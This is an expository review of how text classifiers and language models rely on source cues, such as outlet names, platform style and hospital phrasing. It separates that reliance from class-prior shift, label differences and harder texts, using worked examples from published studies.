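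Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers, in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, checked SHAP on a logistic regression news classifier, whose true weights they knew. The 50 words and phrases with the largest weights included several outlet names, such as "ap", "breitbart" and "cnn". Nearly all were missing from SHAP's top 50, which instead had many words like "in", "it" and "the". The researchers conclude that SHAP failed to capture the source bias and may not suit text.

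That conclusion goes too far, because the two rankings measure different things. For a linear model whose features SHAP treats as independent, the score of word *j* in an article is

*φ*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*ⱼ),

where *w*ⱼ is the word's weight, *x*ⱼ its value in the article and *x̄*ⱼ its average value. The researchers ranked words by the average size of this score over all articles. Suppose an outlet's name has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.5 in the 1% of articles that contain it. It scores 0.99 in those articles but averages only 0.02 overall. A common word with a weight of 0.3 that typically varies by 0.1 averages 0.03, so it ranks higher. The formula also explains a result that they call impossible, a word that pointed to "reliable" in one article and "unreliable" in another. The sign changes when a word is rarer than average.

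Averaging can therefore hide a cue that decides the label in a small share of texts. Looking at the highest scores within individual articles, or separately for each outlet, would be more likely to reveal it.

Even a perfectly accurate attribution would not show that a classifier relies on content. In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) applied SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients to classifiers trained on the Reuters corpus. An example article in the paper still contains the word "reuters". They measured how much the prediction changed when they blanked out the highest-scoring words. For one network, blanking out about five words was enough on average to reverse the label. This tests whether the attribution method found words that affected the prediction. If the deciding word had been "reuters", a method that highlighted it would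 have scored well.

Some cues cannot be highlighted in the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch planted in the training pictures. It often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. An attribution method applied to one of these mistakes mainly highlighted the sheep, because the missing patch had caused the error. The length of a post or the absence of a publisher's usual phrases could mislead a text classifier in the same way.

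A highlighted word can also be both content and a source cue, as "restless" may be in Ajayi and colleagues' anxiety posts. Highlighting it would not show whether the classifier had learned it as content or as a source cue.

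## When a classifier does worse on a new source, must source cues be to blame?

A classifier can do worse on a new source even if it uses only content. Positive texts may be rarer in the new source, or its annotators may have used the same labels for different things. The texts may be shorter, harder or about unfamiliar subjects, and people may express the same attitude in other words. A classifier that relies on source cues will usually do worse too, because the cues are missing from the new source or go with different labels there.

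Researchers can rule out several of these explanations by training a classifier with and without a source, then scoring both versions on the same texts, as in the experiment that withheld 12 news outlets. Many studies instead compare scores on different sources, so they need other ways to separate the causes.

### When positive texts become rarer

Class-prior shift can lower a classifier's F1 even if the classifier handles each kind of text exactly as before. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of positive texts and wrongly flags 5% of negative ones. These are its results on two sets of 10,000 texts:

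| Measure | 50% positive | 5% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive texts found | 4,500 of 5,000 | 450 of 500 |
| Negative texts wrongly flagged | 250 of 5,000 | 475 of 9,500 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.95 |

F1 falls by 29 points while accuracy rises slightly. If *R* is the recall, *F* the false-positive rate and *k* the number of negative texts for each positive one, then

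F1 = 2*R* ÷ (1 + *R* + *kF*).

Only *k* changes between the two columns, from 1 to 19. Class mix can also differ widely between real datasets. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) lists one hate-speech dataset in which 59% of the training texts are hateful and another in which 12% are. The classifier above would have an F1 of 0.93 with the first mix and 0.79 with the second.

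One remedy is to discard negative texts at random until both test sets have the same class mix. This recovered most of the F1 that Verma's linear fake-news classifier had lost on new topics. Another remedy is to recalculate the score with a fixed *k*, which *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposed for precision and F1 so that researchers could compare datasets with different class mixes.

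A researcher can also use measures that do not depend on the mix of classes, such as recall, the false-positive rate and ROC-AUC. Average precision does depend on the mix, although it is threshold-free like ROC-AUC. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) took a classifier's scores for 100 positive and 100 negative examples and repeated each negative score 99 times. ROC-AUC stayed at 0.866, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

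If recall falls and the false-positive rate stays the same, class-prior shift can't be the whole explanation. If both fall, the classifier may only need a lower threshold on the new source. ROC-AUC will show whether it still generally ranks positive texts above negative ones.

### When the same label means different things

Many researchers call class-prior shift "label shift", but *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses that term for a change in which label a given text should have. This can happen when two groups of annotators follow different guidelines. A classifier that learned one set of guidelines perfectly will then make errors on texts labelled under the other, even if it doesn't rely on source cues.

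Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, give a clear example. They trained BERT to find toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages and tested it on tweets from two other datasets. Its accuracy varied greatly from class to class:

| Class of tweets | Dataset | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | Founta | 94% |
| Hateful | Founta | 62% |
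| Racist | Waseem | 35% |
| Sexist | Waseem | 26% |
| Normal | Founta | 96% |

The classifier found 94% of abusive tweets but only 26% of sexist ones. The class definitions explain this gap better than the move to Twitter, which can't explain it alone because both classes come from there. The Wikipedia annotators marked comments as toxic if they were rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and the "abusive" class has a similar definition. The "sexist" class also covers tweets that unjustifiably criticise a minority, and such tweets need not be rude. The Wikipedia data also contained few examples of sexism, so the classifier had little chance to learn to recognise it.

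Merging datasets can hide such differences. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* combines "hate" and "offensive" into one class for three of its sixteen datasets, and warns readers to remember this when comparing results between datasets. One possible remedy is to give a language model each dataset's definition along with the text. However, *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) points out that if the wording of a definition never varies, it becomes a signal for that dataset, which would make it a new source cue.

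### Offensive comments on four Chinese platforms

Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining*, published enough detail to compare several explanations. They trained a Chinese version of RoBERTa on COLD, a dataset of comments about race, gender and region from the platforms Zhihu and Weibo. They then tested it on 500 newly labelled comments from each of four platforms:

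| Test set | Offensive comments | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | F1 expected from class mix | Distance from COLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 40% | 88% | 23% | 0.79 | – | – |
| Weibo | 33% | 34% | 11% | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| Xiaohongshu | 34% | 14% | 9% | 0.22 | 0.76 | 1.69 |
| Tieba | 50% | 49% | 31% | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.32 |
| Zhihu | 46% | 53% | 31% | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The false-positive rates and expected F1 scores are calculated from the published counts. The expected scores are what the classifier would have achieved if its recall and false-positive rate had stayed the same as on COLD. They are far above the actual scores, so class-prior shift explains very little of the fall in F1.

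The last column gives the Proxy-A distance, usually defined as 2(1 − 2*e*), where *e* is a source detector's error rate. It is 0 for a detector that guesses and 2 for a perfect one. On that definition, a distance of 1.67 means that the detector confused Weibo and COLD comments about 8% of the time. For Zhihu, the error rate was 26%.

Ren and colleagues conclude that larger distances go with poorer results. This holds for recall and F1, but balanced accuracy, which takes the false-positive rate into account, is 0.61 on both Weibo and Zhihu, although Weibo is much further from COLD. The classifier seems to have separated the two kinds of comment about equally well on both platforms, but flagged far fewer comments on Weibo.

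A second round of training supports this reading. After Ren and colleagues trained the classifier further on 400 comments it had got wrong, its recall on Weibo rose from 34% to 61%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 11% to 33%. Much of the apparent improvement on Weibo therefore came from the classifier flagging more comments overall.

The distances also depend on more than the platform. COLD contains Weibo comments, yet the new Weibo sample was one of the two furthest from it. Ren and colleagues collected the Weibo and Xiaohongshu comments from trending topics but took the Tieba and Zhihu comments from an existing dataset. How each sample was collected may matter as much as its platform.

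#### Were the labels wrong?

Two annotators labeled each comment independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 92.5% of Zhihu comments but only 62.5% of Tieba comments. Balanced accuracy was nearly the same on both, at 0.61 for Zhihu and 0.59 for Tieba, which suggests that unclear labels did not cause most of the errors. Labeling could still explain the errors if the annotators shared a standard that differed from COLD's. Having them relabel some COLD comments would show whether it did.

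Ren and colleagues also re-examined 192 comments on which the classifier and the label disagreed. They judged the classifier wrong in 114 cases (59%) and the label wrong in 35 (18%), and considered the other 43 (22%) borderline. They take this as evidence that the labels are good.

The audit also suggests that problems with the labels could account for much of the fall in accuracy. The classifier disagreed with the labels on 715 of the 2,000 comments, for an accuracy of 64%. If the audited proportions hold for all 715, about 130 of those labels were wrong and another 160 were borderline. Counting the classifier as correct on all of these comments would raise its accuracy to 79%, close to the 82% implied by the error counts on COLD. This estimate is too generous, because the audit did not look for comments on which the classifier agreed with a wrong label. The same correction would also raise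 the score on COLD, so an audit needs to cover both the old and the new source.

#### Were the comments harder?

Ren and colleagues blame most of the missed comments on sarcasm, metaphor and slang specific to a platform. On Xiaohongshu, 86% of the offensive comments were implicit, with no openly abusive words, and the classifier missed 144 of 168. Harder comments are therefore a plausible explanation for the low recall there. They don't explain the difference between Weibo and Tieba, because about 51% of the offensive comments were implicit on both platforms, but recall was 34% on Weibo and 49% on Tieba. Comparing recall on explicit comments alone would show how much of each drop remains when the comments are closer in difficulty.

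### Unfamiliar topics and harder texts

Researchers can estimate the effect of a known difference between sources by reweighting. Suppose a question-answering model scores 100 on questions with one type of answer and 75 on questions with another. Its average is 87.5 if the types are equally common and 82.5 if the harder type makes up 70% of the questions. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) applied this calculation to a new test set drawn from Reddit. The change in answer types should have lowered scores by 2 to 3 points, but they fell by 14.0 on average. Losses were smaller on questions where annotators agreed on the answer, so difficulty or ambiguity probably explains some of the remaining loss.

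The same approach works for length. Pall and Yadav tested their mental health classifiers on Reddit comments much shorter than the training posts. Cutting the original test posts to the length of the comments would show how much shorter text alone reduces the classifiers' performance.

A more general method comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. It uses a source detector to find texts that could have come from either source, then works as follows, assuming equal numbers of texts from each:

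1. Train a detector to tell the old source from the new one.
2. Weight each old text by the detector's probability that it is new, and each new text by the probability that it is old. Texts typical of one source then count for little.
3. Compare the classifier's error rates on the weighted and unweighted texts.

Suppose the error rate is 10% on the old source and 30% on the new one. On the weighted texts, it is 14% for those from the old source and 20% for those from the new one. The increase of 20 points then has three parts:

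- **Harder but familiar texts** account for 4 points (from 10% to 14%), because the old texts that resemble the new source were already harder than average.
- **A changed relation between text and label** accounts for 6 points (from 14% to 20%), because the classifier makes more errors on similar texts when they come from the new source.
- **Unfamiliar texts** account for 10 points (from 20% to 30%), because the remaining errors are on texts unlike those in the old source.

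This method can show whether differences in labelling deserve attention, but it does not isolate source cues. A new publisher's articles may be unfamiliar both because they lack the old publishers' house style and because they cover other subjects. The method also needs texts that could plausibly have come from either source. With a detector as accurate as the one for COLD and Weibo, few comments would receive much weight.

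Sometimes an unfamiliar topic and a missing source cue are the same thing. More than half the Wikipedia comments that Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used were about matters such as editing, sources and page layout, and very few of these were toxic. A classifier could learn that talk about editing articles means a comment is harmless, which wouldn't help it judge tweets. A classifier they trained only on such topics wrongly flagged many normal tweets.

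They then removed the normal comments on these topics from the full training set. Accuracy improved on every class of tweets, by 4 or 5 points for the hateful, sexist and racist ones. Changing only the ratio of toxic to normal comments improved accuracy on offensive tweets but lowered it on normal ones, so the Wikipedia-specific comments themselves had lowered accuracy somewhat. But the classifier still found only 30% of sexist tweets after they were removed, so most of its failure on those tweets must have had other causes.

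### Treating a platform like a survey mode

People may express the same attitude differently on two platforms, even when the guidelines and topics are identical. Character limits, anonymity and the expected audience affect what they write. Ikram and Haig (2026), in *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?*, compare this to survey research, where the same person may answer a question differently by telephone and on paper. They propose treating the platform as a survey mode and testing whether a classifier's scores mean the same thing on each platform.

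Their main test is for measurement invariance. Let *θ* be the attitude that researchers want to measure, *X* an observable sign of it and *G* the platform. Measurement is invariant if

*P*(*X* | *θ*, *G*) = *P*(*X* | *θ*),

so people with the same attitude are equally likely to show the sign on every platform. Differential item functioning is a failure of this condition for a particular sign. For example, if people who are equally angry about a tax swear on Twitter but write long explanations on Reddit, swearing indicates anger differently on the two platforms.

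Ikram and Haig plan to apply this to comments on British economic policy in six steps:

1. Compare sentiment labels across platforms around the same events, such as the government's "mini-budget" of September 2022.
2. Check how reliable the labels are on each platform, using human annotations.
3. Test for invariance and differential item functioning.
4. Adjust for differences in the mix of events and in how quickly people respond.
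5. If the evidence allows, put the platforms' scores on a common scale.
6. Simulate the cost of skipping the other steps.

They also require two classifiers trained on independently produced labels to show the same pattern, so that a fault in one classifier is not mistaken for a property of the platform.

So far, they have carried out only the simulation. It gives every platform the same underlying sentiment but a different bias, amount of noise and threshold for calling a comment positive or negative. Across 500 runs, an index that pooled the platforms' scores had the wrong sign on an average of 13.8 days out of 60, compared with 0.8 days for an index adjusted for the platforms' differences.

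These figures come from a single configuration that does not represent any real platform. The pooled index was wrong on 4.5 days when the difference between platforms was half as large, and on 42.9 days when it was one and a half times as large. The pooled index was never wrong when sentiment before the event was slightly negative instead of slightly positive. The adjusted index also used the exact settings of the simulation, an advantage that no real study would have.

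With real data, someone has to estimate those settings, and the proposed method assumes that people on every platform feel the same on average about each event. If Reddit users really dislike a budget more than Twitter users do, the adjustment will remove that difference too. Ikram and Haig acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the platform from differences in who chooses to use it. Randomly assigning people to platforms, or comparing posts by the same people on both, would help.

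They also cite evidence that platforms can be equivalent. A 2023 study by Liu and colleagues applied models trained on Facebook posts to the Facebook posts and text messages of 120 people. For six of the eight models, the correlation between the model's scores and people's self-reports did not differ significantly between the two platforms. With only 120 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The correlation would also stay the same if every score were higher by the same amount on one platform, the kind of bias that can give a pooled index the wrong sign.

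Inserting source cues into otherwise unchanged posts, as Chun and colleagues did with news articles, helps separate this problem from a source shortcut. If the classifier does worse only because people express themselves differently on the two platforms, the cues should not change its predictions. Comparing the classifier with human readers would not reveal the difference in expression, because the readers see the same text and may misjudge the writer's attitude in the same way.

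### When is the source legitimate evidence?

Whether reliance on the source is a fault depends on what the classifier is for. Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found that few used the statistical definition of a spurious correlation, one that is not causal. Researchers objected to a correlation because it would not generalise (44% of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could cause harm (28%) or was not something a human would use (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason.

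Some of these objections can apply when others don't. Many people consider the publisher when deciding whether to believe a story, so using it is human-like. The publisher may also predict reliability well for as long as it keeps its standards. But relying on it can be unfair to an accurate article on a disreputable site, and doesn't help with a publisher the classifier has never seen.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, study how the recommendation algorithm of X (formerly Twitter) spreads misinformation. They label tweets by source, using the credibility of the websites the tweets link to, because when the algorithm first recommends a new tweet, no one has checked its claim, but the website's record is already available.

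Checking a sample of articles can show how far such a record can be trusted. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017) checked 50 random articles from sites that fact-checkers and journalists had flagged, and found that fewer than 15% were verified. If seven of the 50 were verified, the rate would be 14%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 26%. At that rate, a site's record would help decide which articles to check first, but a classifier that used only the record would label every accurate article on those sites as misinformation.

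Recognising a publisher can be a shortcut even when researchers want to judge the publisher itself. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) rates the credibility of 300 websites from their articles. A language model that recognised a website could repeat a rating it had seen in training without assessing the articles. The researchers therefore asked Llama 3.3 to identify 60 of the websites from article texts alone, and it could not do so correctly.

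The correlation also has to exist where people will use the classifier. In Ding and colleagues' clinical notes, the hospital predicted drug abuse largely because of how researchers had sampled the patients, so knowing the hospital would be poor evidence about new patients. By contrast, someone who posts on r/SuicideWatch is more likely to be suicidal. A moderator for all of Reddit could reasonably use that information, and could get it from the forum's name instead of having a classifier infer it from the writing. It wouldn't help a moderator of r/teenagers, because every post there comes from the same forum.

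## Do larger or general-purpose language models rely less on source cues?

Most of the classifiers in the earlier experiments were about the size of BERT, which has roughly 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Many people now classify texts with language models that have billions of parameters, often without training them for the task. Better text understanding makes shortcuts less necessary, but it may also make them easier to learn. For example, DistilBERT did worse than a linear model on Verma's new topics.

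### Three ways to classify with a language model

The risk depends partly on how the user gives the model its task:

| Use | What the user provides | Can the model learn a link between source and label from the user's data? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Many labelled texts for training | Yes |
| Few-shot prompting | A few labelled texts in the prompt | Yes, from those examples |
| Zero-shot prompting | Instructions and the text to classify | No |

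In all three cases, the model can also use associations from its earlier training. Even a zero-shot model might recognise a Politico article by its stock sentences and label it according to what other texts say about Politico.

Few-shot prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, but the model can still follow a pattern in the examples, such as every cyberbullying example being a tweet. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study that planted misleading patterns in prompt examples, as part of the research showing that language models often rely on spurious correlations.

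A zero-shot model can't have learned from Ajayi and colleagues' collection to associate tweets with cyberbullying, so its cross-group error rate would be a useful estimate of *d*, the rate for a classifier that reads only content. The estimate would be rough, because the model might have learned the same association elsewhere or seen the public datasets and their labels in earlier training. Ajayi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS 120B without training it, but they had to discard so many of its answers that a cross-group rate would be hard to interpret.

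### Planted shortcuts in fine-tuned models

Zhou, Tang and colleagues compared BERT with three models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. They fine-tuned each model on texts with one of three kinds of planted shortcut:

- **Occurrence.** In one version, they added "honestly" to none of the one-star Yelp reviews, a quarter of the two-star ones and so on, up to all the five-star ones.
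- **Style.** A language model rewrote the texts so that, for example, high ratings went with formal language and low ratings with casual language.
- **Concept.** They joined reviews of how a beer felt in the mouth to reviews of its aroma or appearance, choosing between the two according to the rating.

They then tested the models on texts with the same pattern and on texts with the pattern reversed. The table gives the fall in macro F1 between the two tests, in points. The averages are calculated from the published scores:

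| Planted shortcut | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" (Yelp) | 31 | 4 | 56 | 10 |
| Formal or casual (Yelp) | 22 | 3 | 10 | 25 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway (Yelp) | 33 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Formal or casual (emotions) | 49 | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway (emotions) | 45 | 31 | 34 | 37 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 33 | 11 | 16 | 15 |

The Llama models were more robust than BERT on average, but the smallest Llama was the most robust. Of the planted features, style is the most like a publisher's or forum's habits, and it badly misled all four models on the emotions data. Zhou, Tang and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may be more susceptible to subtle shortcuts because it can detect them.

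The 56-point fall for Llama 2 13B was the largest but not statistically significant, so the result probably varied widely between training runs. Something other than size also matters, because BERT and RoBERTa are similar in size, yet Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT relied on more of the surface patterns they tested.

### Newer models on unfamiliar datasets

More recent studies have tested larger models by withholding datasets. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, fine-tuned several models to detect hate speech, using one of three datasets at a time. They tested each model on the same dataset and on four others. These are AUROCs averaged over the three training datasets:

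| Model | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.860 | 0.698 |
| RoBERTa | 0.878 | 0.733 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.911 | 0.809 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.917 | 0.877 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.926 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.926 | 0.872 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.926 | 0.849 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.923 | 0.792 |

BERT lost 16 points on unfamiliar datasets, while Gemma 3 4B lost only 4. But Gemma models with more than 4 billion parameters did no better on new datasets, and Mistral 24B did worse than Mistral 7B. With one training dataset, Mistral 24B's AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.658. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the researchers trained the models above 8 billion parameters in a compressed form.

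It doesn't isolate source cues either. The datasets define hate speech differently, and a model with a better grasp of language should do better on unfamiliar texts even if it relies on source cues as much as BERT does.

*From Specialization to Generalization* tested Qwen3 4B on 17 tasks, mostly hate-speech classification. The model's average score was 50.4 with zero-shot prompting, 56.4 after fine-tuning on dozens of other datasets, and 70.3 when the training data also included the task's own dataset. GPT-5 mini scored 55.3 without fine-tuning. The roughly 14-point gain from adding the task's own dataset could come from source cues, but also from learning how each dataset defines its labels.

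Fine-tuning on other datasets lowered the score on six tasks. Three of these involved deciding whether abuse had a specific target. The share of training examples that had one was 51% in one of the three datasets, and 85% and 88% in the other two. A model trained on the others could therefore have learned to expect the wrong mix of labels without relying on any source cue.

### Does prompting avoid the problem?

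Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, planted shortcuts in 16 misinformation datasets. They had Llama 3 8B rewrite the texts so that a feature such as formal language went with one label in training and the other in testing. They trained classifiers on numerical summaries of the texts from BERT and DeBERTa, a related model, and prompted Mistral and Llama 3 without training them. The table gives the average accuracy:

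| Planted feature | BERT | DeBERTa | Mistral, prompted | Llama 3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 80.2% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 19.2% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 6.7% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 6.4% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| Young or old writer | 73.4% | 74.6% | 54.5% | 53.8% |

The trained classifiers relied so heavily on the planted features that they got most test texts wrong. Some trained with the sentiment shortcut also improved on an ordinary sentiment test. The writer's age had little effect, probably because the rewriting failed to convey it. Expert readers could barely tell the "young" and "old" versions apart.

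Wan and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the prompted models are robust because they can capture deeper meaning. Mistral and Llama 3 never saw the training data, so they could not have learned the planted link. They were also poor at the task to begin with. A fair comparison would fine-tune them on the altered texts or put some of those texts in the prompt as examples.

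A model that isn't trained on the user's data can also be less accurate on new sources than one that is. In Girón and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 4B with zero-shot prompting had an AUROC of 0.619 on the HateXplain dataset. After fine-tuning on either of two other datasets, it reached 0.826. Fine-tuning on another dataset also beat zero-shot prompting on the remaining four datasets. Few-shot prompting may not help, since *From Specialization to Generalization* found no few-shot prompt that beat its zero-shot one.

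Girón and colleagues also tried a compromise in which a language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it targets a protected group, and a small decision tree learns to predict the label from the answers. The tree never receives the text, so it can't learn to associate a certain layout or stock phrase with hate speech, although the answers may still differ between sources. On unfamiliar datasets, this method beat fine-tuning the same language model in 8 of 24 comparisons. The biggest gain was for Mistral 24B trained on HateXplain, from 0.658 to 0.901.

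### Rewriting texts to remove shortcuts

Wan and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts by having a language model rewrite every text before training and testing. Paraphrasing raised the BERT classifier's accuracy from 7.0% to 63.4% when the planted feature was word choice, but only from 9.1% to 14.7% when it was sentiment. Summarising worked better for sentiment, raising accuracy to 40.0%. Neither method restored accuracy to the original 78.1%. On the texts with an imagined age or gender, where there was little shortcut to remove, rewriting lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points.

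A language model's rewriting introduced these shortcuts, so another rewrite may remove them unusually well. Natural source cues seem harder to remove. For example, Sun and colleagues' detector often still identified which chat model had written a text after the text had been paraphrased or summarised.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they estimate *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of label *y* given text *x*. A generative classifier estimates *P*(*x* | *y*), the probability of the text given the label. If the labels are equally common, it chooses the one that makes the text most probable. Li and colleagues (2025) argued that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts, but their evidence came mostly from images.

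*Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It compared two small networks of nearly equal size on artificial data in which a misleading feature matched the label 90% of the time. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy than the discriminative one. The result was the same with two transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. These experiments held the basic design fixed but used lists of numbers instead of text.

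Their main text experiments compared BERT with GPT-2, which differ in more than the type of classification. Their results for GPT-2 alone, on a dataset of toxic and harmless comments, allow a better comparison. A version with about 120 million parameters had a worst-group accuracy of 37% when it calculated how probable the whole comment was under each label, and 54% when it read the comment first and then predicted the label. The researchers used only one random seed, but the second method had higher worst-group accuracy at all four model sizes.

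People usually give a chat model the text and then ask for a label, which is closer to the second method, so the weakness of purely generative classifiers may not apply to ordinary prompting. In the same experiment, making BERT larger helped little. Its worst-group accuracy was 38% with 3 million parameters, 43% with 30 million and 42% with 120 million.

### When the prompt names the source

A prompt can also state the source directly, for example by giving the outlet's name with an article. Unlike a source cue in the text, the name doesn't require the model to infer where the text came from, and the user can leave it out.

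Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a statement's stated author affects how much language models agree with it. Four models, including DeepSeek Reasoner and OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, including no stated author, "a person" and "a person from China".

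Average agreement was above 90% when no author was stated. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international relations, where Grok 2's agreement fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by 3. DeepSeek rated one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The text was identical, so the attribution probably caused the change.

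Outlets can have a similar effect. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025), a language model changed its label for a video to "conservative" when told that the video came from Newsmax, a conservative outlet, even though the title gave no sign of this. Naming the channel changed few labels for political videos by influencers and pundits, probably because the model lacked information about them. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source cues bias human judgements of fallacies more than they bias language models' judgements.

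Irrelevant details other than the source can also affect a model's answers. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital notes documented each of 16 diseases, and changed only the word in the prompt that gave the patient's gender. Depending on the disease, the answer changed for 9.7% to 53.5% of notes. The model had no task-specific training, so any association with gender came from its earlier training. Some of the changes may just reflect sensitivity to wording, and swapping a neutral word would help to measure this. Telling the model to rely only on clinical findings introduced more errors than it corrected.

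These experiments show that a model can act on what it associates with a stated source or patient, but not that it would recognise a source from the text alone. Llama 3.3 failed to do so in the study of website credibility. Even so, a model might associate an outlet's style with a political leaning without being able to name the outlet.

Researchers could test this with Chun and colleagues' stock sentences. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) used few-shot prompting to classify 12,000 news articles by political leaning and presented the results as confusion matrices. Repeating the classification with a stock sentence from another outlet added to each article, and again with a neutral sentence added instead, would show whether source cues in the text changed the labels.

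### The missing test on current models

Fine-tuned models with billions of parameters usually handle planted shortcuts and unfamiliar datasets better than BERT does, but making them even larger doesn't reliably help. It is unknown whether they also rely less on natural source cues. The studies that re-paired labels with real sources used BERT, GPT-2 and fixed numerical summaries from models such as Llama 2, and no one appears to have repeated the test on current large models.

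Researchers could use Ding and colleagues' hospital passages to test whether larger or general-purpose models rely less on source cues. They could fine-tune several sizes of one current model on passages in which drug abuse was more common at one hospital, then test them with the rates reversed. For few-shot prompting, they could keep the test passages fixed and reverse which hospital supplied the drug-abuse examples in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples to reverse, so they could compare the model's confusion matrices for the two hospitals, then add phrases typical of one hospital to passages from the other and count how many predictions changed.
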